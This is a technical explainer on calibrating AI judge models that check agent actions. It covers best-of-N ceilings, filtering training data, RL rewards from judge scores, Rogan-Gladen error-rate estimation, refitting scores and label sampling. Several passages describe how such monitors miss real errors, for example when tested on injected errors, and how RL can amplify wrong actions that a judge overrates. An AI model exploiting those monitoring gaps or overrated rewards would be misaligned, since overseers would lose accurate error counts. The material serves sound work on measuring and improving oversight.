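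GUI-Critic-R1 lowered the UI-TARS score on OSWorld by five points, which its test results would not predict. On OS-Critic Bench, its accuracy and F1 imply a catch rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. If every new proposal were as likely to be right as the first, blocking actions at those rates would reduce errors, because the judge rejects a larger share of wrong actions than of correct ones. So either the judge did worse on this agent's desktop actions than on the test, or the agent's new proposals were worse than its first ones, or both. Worse proposals are plausible after a false alarm, because the agent has just received feedback that its correct action was wrong.

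### Choosing among several proposals

When a judge only picks the best of several proposals, its scores don't need to be calibrated. Wang and colleagues designed GAIA to run the highest-scoring of the agent's eight proposals, or the first if the judge rejects them all. Prior correction keeps the scores in the same order, so a wrong base rate can't change which proposal scores highest, only how often GAIA falls back on the first. The fallback does harm only when the proposals differ and the judge would have ranked a better one above the first. Always running the highest-scoring proposal would remove the need for a threshold.

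Selection can make good use of a judge whose alarms are mostly false. Take the judge from the worked example, and suppose the system runs a random proposal from those it accepts. If 95% of proposals are correct, the share of accepted proposals that are correct is

0.95 × 0.83 / (0.95 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.17) = 98.9%

The error rate therefore falls from 5% to 1.1%, even though only 20% of this judge's rejections are justified. A false rejection does little harm because another correct proposal is usually available. This assumes that the proposals are independent. If the agent makes the same mistake in all eight, no judge can select a correct action.

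### The ceiling on best-of-N

Misses limit how much more sampling can help. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for a judge that only accepts or rejects. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct and m the miss rate, and suppose the judge has no false alarms. As the number of candidates grows, the chance of selecting a correct one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)m)

This is because the judge accepts every correct candidate and a share m of the wrong ones, and cannot choose between those it accepts. With p = 0.5, the ceiling is 59% at the original Qwen judge's miss rate of 69.3%, and 68% at PRISM's miss rate of 47.1%.

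Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false alarms merely slow the search, while misses cap its accuracy. But their proof for false alarms assumes a judge with no misses. If the judge has both, with a false-alarm rate f, the ceiling becomes

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m]

so false alarms lower it too. With the two judges' actual false-alarm rates of 4.3% and 12.7%, the ceilings are 58% and 65%. PRISM's advantage shrinks from nine points to seven.

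The theorem also assumes that candidates are independent and that p is the same for every task. If half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the first formula gives ceilings of 53% and 57% instead of 59% and 68%. The hard tasks lower the ceilings because most of the candidates the judge accepts on them are wrong.

A system can reach the ceiling with few candidates. With p = 0.5, the judge from the worked example, and a fallback to the first candidate, accuracy is about 67% with two candidates, 79% with four and 83% with eight. More candidates would add almost nothing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that misses reduce accuracy by at most the number of candidates times the average miss rate. With eight candidates and a judge that misses 1% of errors, for example, misses reduce accuracy by at most 8 points.

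More sampling can even do harm when the system may decline to answer and a wrong answer is worse than none. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this for programs checked by imperfect tests and finds that the best number of attempts was three or fewer, even if computing was free. The tasks still unsolved after several attempts are mostly ones the model can't do, so an answer that eventually passes is likely to be wrong. The exact number depends on the models and tests of 2024, but the same problem can arise whenever a system keeps retrying until a judge accepts an answer.

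The ceiling doesn't apply directly to a judge with graded scores, because the system can choose between accepted candidates. GAIA does this, so its limit depends on how many wrong actions get the highest scores. A judge that occasionally gives a wrong action a near-perfect score can become less accurate as the number of candidates grows, even if its AUROC is high. Agrawal and colleagues' best-of-N experiments instead added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, so PRISM's gains there don't test the theorem.

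### Filtering and rewarding training data

A judge can also select training examples for the next agent. Wu and colleagues collected 10,000 phone actions from two agents and used them to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 10.3% to 12.1%. When they instead trained it only on the actions that OS-Oracle accepted, it reached 15.5%. They used two passes over the filtered set and one over the full set to balance the amount of training. Filtering added only four successes across the 116 tasks, so this is weak evidence that it helps.

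A missed error does more harm here than a single bad action, because the new agent learns to imitate it. If 20% of the collected actions were wrong, and OS-Oracle had the same catch and false-alarm rates as on its test, 13% of the accepted actions would still be wrong. OS-Oracle can't recognise these errors, so it would probably also miss them when checking the new agent.

A false alarm usually just discards a good example, which does little harm if there are plenty. False alarms do more harm if they cluster. For example, a judge that rejects every click on a Back icon would remove all such clicks from the training data, and the new agent might never learn to use the icon.

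In reinforcement learning, overrated errors can become more frequent. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard result for training that rewards good actions but penalises departures from the agent's original behaviour. With β as the strength of that penalty, the best policy has

new odds of the wrong action = old odds × exp[(reward for wrong − reward for right) / β]

In an invented example, an agent takes a particular wrong action 5% of the time and the right one otherwise. If the judge scores the wrong action 1.0 and the right one 0.9, and β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the wrong action by e², or about 7.4. The agent would then take the wrong action 28% of the time.

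If the reward is the log-odds of "correct", a wrong base rate adds the same constant to every action's reward, and the constant cancels in the formula. If the reward is the probability itself, a wrong base rate changes the gaps between actions' rewards. This can't make a wrong action score above a right one, but it can make the agent learn some distinctions too strongly and others too weakly.

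## How to correct the scores and estimate the true error rate

A developer can often correct a judge's scores without retraining the judge. The method depends on whether the developer has the agent's error rate, a log of its actions, or a sample of actions that people have labelled.

### With a known error rate

Prior correction requires only the share of errors in the training data and the error rate in use. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates it with a simulation in which only the class shares change. The uncorrected scores were clearly miscalibrated, and rescaling them made them almost perfectly calibrated. Estimated class shares worked about as well as the true ones.

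Even a rough estimate of the error rate helps. If we assume a rate of 5%, a score of 0.9 from a judge trained on an equal split of correct and wrong examples becomes 0.32. The correct score would be 0.50 if the true rate is 10%, and 0.19 if it is 2.5%. In both cases, 0.32 is closer to the correct score than 0.9 is.

Developers seldom know the rate per action, though, because benchmarks usually report how many tasks an agent fails. They have to estimate it.

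### With unlabelled actions only

The share of actions that the judge flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Rogan and Gladen showed how to adjust for both in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), a paper about medical tests. If a share e of the actions are wrong, then

flagged share = e × catch rate + (1 − e) × false-alarm rate

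and solving for e gives

e = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge from the earlier example, with a catch rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, flags 20% of a new agent's actions. The estimated error rate is (0.20 − 0.17) / (0.83 − 0.17), or 4.5%.

The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 16%, the estimate would be 6.0%, and at 18% it would be 3.1%. If the judge had flagged only 15% of the actions, the estimate would be −3%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal-health surveys, treats a negative result as a sign that the assumed test rates don't fit the data. A negative result can also occur by chance in a small sample.

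Rogan-Gladen uses only the judge's verdicts. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the full scores:

1. Take the training share as the first guess of the error rate.
2. Apply prior correction to every score, using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected scores to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

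In the invented table of 100 actions from the start, the judge was trained on an equal split, so the first guess at the error rate is 50%. The raw scores average 38.6%, which becomes the second guess. Correcting the scores for that rate lowers the average to 31.8%, and further rounds give 27.7% and 25.1%. After nine rounds, the guess is within one percentage point of the true rate, 20%.

The iteration fails if the scores aren't calibrated on data like the training data. If this judge's odds were all twice as high, its ranking would be the same, but the iteration would settle at 48% instead of 20%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 20%, provided the developer had measured the catch rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

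The method of calibration matters too. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) tested temperature scaling, a common method that multiplies all the log-odds by one number. On a set of small photographs, the average prediction still differed from the true class shares, even when those shares had not changed. The iteration relies on averages, so this bias carries over into its estimate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that when the calibration also removes this bias, the iteration has consistently beaten two methods based on rates like those in Rogan-Gladen. The iteration also requires a reasonably accurate classifier.

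### How precise the corrected rate is

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate come from a finite number of labelled actions, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply Rogan-Gladen to language-model judges and calculate a confidence interval. With F for the flagged share, C for the catch rate and A for the false-alarm rate, the variance of the estimated error rate is about

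[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − e)² A(1 − A)/m₀ + e² C(1 − C)/m₁] / (C − A)²

where n is the number of unlabelled actions, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled correct and wrong actions.

In simulations with 1,000 unlabelled answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected share almost never did. In a test on human preferences between chatbots, the corrected intervals were also reliable, but were 18 to 27 points wide.

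In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points. But the corrected accuracy in that example is exactly 0, so the interval can extend only upward. If half the answers were correct, the same judge and 200 labels would give an interval about 18 points wide.

The problem is worse for rare errors. If the two rates behind the 4.5% estimate above were measured on 100 correct and 100 wrong actions, the standard error would be 5.4 points and the 95% interval would run from 0 to about 15%, even with unlimited unlabelled actions. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labelling more wrong actions would hardly help.

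A developer who can label 200 randomly chosen actions from the new agent would estimate its error rate more precisely by taking the share that are wrong than by using the labels for a Rogan-Gladen correction. The standard error of the estimate is about 1.5 percentage points with the first method and 4.0 with the second.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive when the judge-based estimate is more precise than a direct count. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong actions must be at least 85% accurate when half the actions are wrong, and about 96% accurate when 5% are. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot preferences met this condition, although the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. Rogan-Gladen is therefore most useful when a developer can reuse old labels, which requires the judge's two rates to stay the same.

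### Error rates borrowed from another model

The judge's rates can change a lot depending on which model it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions by two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, then used the judge's rates on Qwen's answers to correct the estimates for both models.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
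|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 28% | 23% |
| Judge's catch rate | 40% | 35% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 1% | 25% |
| Share flagged | 17% | 30% |
| Estimated error rate, using the rates from Qwen | 42% | 76% |

Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the flagged shares made it look 12.7 points less accurate, and the correction widened the apparent gap to 33 points. The 95% interval for the corrected difference excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion would have looked well supported.

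The judge falsely flagged a quarter of Gemma's correct answers, and the correction treated most of those flags as errors. Using the judge's rates on Gemma's own answers didn't solve the problem, because the catch rate was only nine points above the false-alarm rate. The resulting interval for Gemma's error rate ran from 0 to 100%.

Part of the difference may come from the task. The judge saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the right answer. Fiedler compared its verdict with the answer key. If the judge rejected poor reasoning behind a right answer, that counted as a false alarm, and Gemma may have given more right answers with poor reasoning.

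Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from each model and combining the direct count with the judge's verdicts:

estimate = error rate among labelled actions + λ × (flagged share among all actions − flagged share among labelled actions)

If the labelled actions include more flagged ones than usual, the second term lowers the estimate. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance, so λ is near zero for a useless judge and the estimate relies almost entirely on the direct count. In the biology test, this method correctly favoured Gemma, though it estimated the gap at 15 points instead of 5.

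For the judge with rates of 83% and 17%, the best λ at a 5% error rate is about 0.19. This value cuts the variance by 13%, as much as collecting 15% more labels would.

### Refitting the scores on labelled actions

Labelled actions from real use can also recalibrate the scores. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Changing b moves every score in the same direction, as prior correction does, but the size of the shift comes from labels rather than from an assumed error rate. Changing a makes the scores more or less extreme.

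Isotonic regression can fit any mapping from old scores to new ones in which a higher old score never gets a lower new one. Suppose people label 200 actions in four groups of 50, from the lowest scores to the highest, and find 2%, 8%, 4% and 30% of them wrong. The error rate falls between the two middle groups, so the method merges them and gives both a score of 0.06, their combined error rate. Isotonic regression can fit more shapes than Platt scaling, but it needs more labels. If a is positive, neither method reverses the order of two actions, though isotonic regression can create ties.

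*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) shows that a refitted judge's scores can become too high when the error rate changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied Platt scaling to a judge of maths answers, using 1,024 labelled answers from four models, and then used the judge's scores as rewards to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B. On ordinary training problems, the scores stayed fairly accurate, though slightly too low. On problems that Qwen3 mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

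The judge still ranked answers well on the hard problems, with an AUROC of 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, however, it accepted only 65% of the correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 35%. It also accepted 9% to 10% of the wrong ones.

The change in the error rate could explain much of the miscalibration. About 36% of the labelled answers were correct, so the probabilities of "correct" would be too high on problems where only 17% of answers are correct. Correcting the probabilities would lower all of them, and even fewer correct answers would reach the 0.5 threshold. A developer who wants to recognise more correct answers also has to lower the threshold.

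Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the judge on about 100 labelled hard answers, but they had not yet tried this. They did refit it on 100 labelled programming answers, which lowered its calibration error on programming from 0.142 to 0.090. Before refitting, only 74% of the programs the judge scored above 0.9 were correct. Refitting can lower such scores to the right average, but it can't identify the faulty programs, because the judge doesn't run them.

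### The same score for different models

A refit on scores alone gives two cases with the same score the same corrected probability, even if their chances of being wrong differ. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with process reward models. The paper treats the score of a partial maths solution as the chance that the model writing it would reach the right answer. That chance depends on the model, but the judge isn't told which model it is. The table gives the calibration error of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on ordinary competition problems (MATH500) and much harder ones (AIME).

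| Model writing the solution | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.236 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.355 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.508 |

The scores were mostly too high. Park and colleagues conclude that the judge overrates weaker models more. The MATH500 results fit this conclusion, but on AIME the weakest of the six models they tested had the smallest error.

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling helped with weak models, whose chances of success the judge consistently overestimated, but these methods often failed on AIME. Park and colleagues instead retrained the judge's final layer for each model, using the outcomes of many continuations. This lowered the error for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME from 0.508 to 0.069.

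They then used the judge to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem, up to 64. Because the original scores were too optimistic, this method usually sampled only one. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B then got 23% of the answers right, compared with 48% when it always sampled 64 solutions. With the retrained judge, it got 46% right and used 64% as many samples as it would with a fixed 64 per problem.

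This kind of score differs from the probability that a step is wrong, because a weak model can write a correct step and fail later. But a judge of agent actions has a similar problem if its input doesn't identify the agent. For example, a tap on a plausible button may be wrong more often when a weak agent proposes it.

### Refitting or Rogan-Gladen

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared the two approaches on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers with human preferences. Their method refits the judge's scores, averages them over all the answers, and adds the average remaining error on the labelled ones. With the same labels, its 95% intervals were ±1.5 points, compared with about ±14 points for Rogan-Gladen. Rogan-Gladen divides by the gap between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate, which magnifies errors when the gap is small, and here it was only about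 40 points. It also ignores the difference between a score of 0.55 and one of 0.95.

The result reversed when the class balance of the labelled sample changed. People preferred the first answer in about 51% of the test pairs. When such pairs made up 30% of the labelled sample, the refitted estimate was 14 points too low, and at 70% it was 14 points too high. Rogan-Gladen's bias stayed below 0.7 points, because its two rates don't depend on the balance.

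Refitting on equal numbers of correct and wrong actions would therefore bring back the problem that an equal split caused in training. A developer can instead refit on randomly chosen actions, or weight each labelled action by one over its chance of selection. If people label every flagged action and a tenth of the others, each labelled action that wasn't flagged should count ten times.

Landesberg and Narayan also recommend checking a refitted judge before reusing it on a new model. The check compares the average refitted score with the average of 50 to 200 fresh labels. In their main experiment, three models passed. A fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful, failed because the judge overrated its answers by 31 points on average.

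A check with 200 labels can't detect small differences between low error rates. If an agent errs on 5% of its actions, the standard error is 1.5 points, so a judge that put the rate at 3% could easily pass. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, so it helps to compare low and high scores with the labels separately.

### When the test errors are not the real ones

Like prior correction, the iteration and the Rogan-Gladen estimator assume that wrong actions look the same in testing as in use, and that correct actions do too. Injected errors can break this assumption, so the choice of training errors affects the correction for an equal split.

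Suppose a judge trained and tested on injected errors catches 90% of them but only 50% of real ones. It flags 5% of correct actions in both settings, and 10% of the agent's actions are wrong. It then flags 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of all actions. The developer uses the catch rate from the injected test and gets

(0.095 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 5.3%

which is about half the true rate.

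More unlabelled actions would reduce the random variation in this estimate but not its bias. On average, the estimate would still be (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.53, times the true rate.

| | Developer's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| All actions that are wrong | 5.3% | 10% |
| Flagged actions that are wrong | 50% | 53% |
| Unflagged actions that are wrong | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The mistake is hard to notice from the alarms, because about half of them are correct, as the developer expects. But the actions the judge lets through contain nearly ten times as many errors as estimated.

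Unlabelled actions may not reveal the problem either. A developer can apply Rogan-Gladen at several thresholds and check whether the estimates agree, but in this example they could agree despite the problem. If 53% of the real errors get scores like those of injected errors, and the other 47% get scores like those of correct actions, the judge catches 50% of real errors, and the estimate is 5.3% at every threshold. The iteration would also arrive at 5.3%, because it would count that 47% as correct actions.

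Knowing the true error rate isn't enough to correct the scores. If we treat the judge's two verdicts as its only scores and use the true error rate of 10%, prior correction based on the test with injected errors gives unflagged actions a 1.2% chance of being wrong and flagged ones a 67% chance. The true figures are 5.5% and 53%.

The estimate can be too high if the correct actions used to test the judge differ from the agent's. A judge tested on correct actions from human recordings may flag an agent's unusual but valid actions more often. Suppose the judge catches 90% of wrong actions, as measured, but flags 8% of the agent's correct actions instead of the measured 5%. If 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, the corrected estimate is 4.5%.

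*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption by treating each class as a mixture of subclasses and using unlabelled data to estimate how their shares have changed. For a judge, this could correct for a test set with too many mistimed stops and too few wrong taps. The method can't recover a kind of error missing from the test set, and it fails if real wrong taps look different from injected ones.

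Refitting on fresh labels from real use works even if the injected errors are unrealistic. In the example, it would give flagged actions a score of about 0.53 and unflagged ones about 0.055. The judge would still miss half the errors, but the developer would know how likely an unflagged action is to be wrong.

### How many labels a check needs

People have to label more actions when errors are rarer. The table shows how many randomly chosen actions they need to label to estimate the error rate to within half its value with 95% confidence (for example, 5% plus or minus 2.5 points), and how many to find 50 errors on average.

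| Error rate | Labels to estimate the rate | Labels to find 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 500 |
| 5% | 290 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 50,000 |

Fifty errors are enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 11 points. If people label 300 random actions and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because the 95% upper limit after labeling n actions with no errors found is about 3/n.

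People can detect a large mismatch with fewer labels if they check unflagged actions. In the example with injected errors, the developer expects about one error in 200 unflagged actions, but people would find about 11. If the agent's error rate were 1% instead of 10%, people would have to check about 1,000 unflagged actions, and they would find around five errors instead of the expected 0.6.

Checking only the flagged actions, where most of the visible errors are, shows what share of the flags are correct, but not how many errors the judge misses. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* discusses the same problem in medicine, where usually only people with a positive result get a follow-up test.

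It is better to sample flagged and unflagged actions separately. Suppose the judge in the example has read 10,000 actions and flagged 950, and people can label 1,000. If they label 200 flagged and 800 unflagged actions, they will find about 105 and 44 errors. Weighting each group by its share of all actions gives

0.095 × 105/200 + 0.905 × 44/800 = 10%

The standard error is 0.8 points, compared with 0.95 for 1,000 labels chosen at random, so this sample is as precise as about 1,400 random labels. It also contains about 150 errors, compared with 100 in the random sample, which helps in refitting the scores and training the next judge. This split is close to the best one for estimating the error rate. Most of the labels go to unflagged actions because they are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces many errors.

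A developer can also sample unflagged actions more heavily if their scores are near the threshold, but sampling the rest at a very low rate makes the estimate unstable. If people label only one in 200 of the lowest-scoring actions, each error they find counts as 200 errors. In a set of 10,000 actions, one such error adds two percentage points to the estimated error rate.

The labelled actions should come from many runs, because errors cluster within runs. If people label 20 actions from each of 50 runs, and the correlation between errors in the same run is 0.1, the 1,000 labels give an estimate only about as precise as 345 independent labels would. Labelling one action from each of 1,000 runs avoids this loss of precision, but people then have to read the context of many more runs.

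Mistakes in the labels also distort the estimate. If people wrongly mark 2% of correct actions as errors, a true error rate of 1% looks like about 3%. Having a second person review every action marked as wrong removes many of these false errors, and it takes little work because there are few such actions. A smaller random sample of the actions marked correct also needs a second review, because the first reviewer will have missed some errors.
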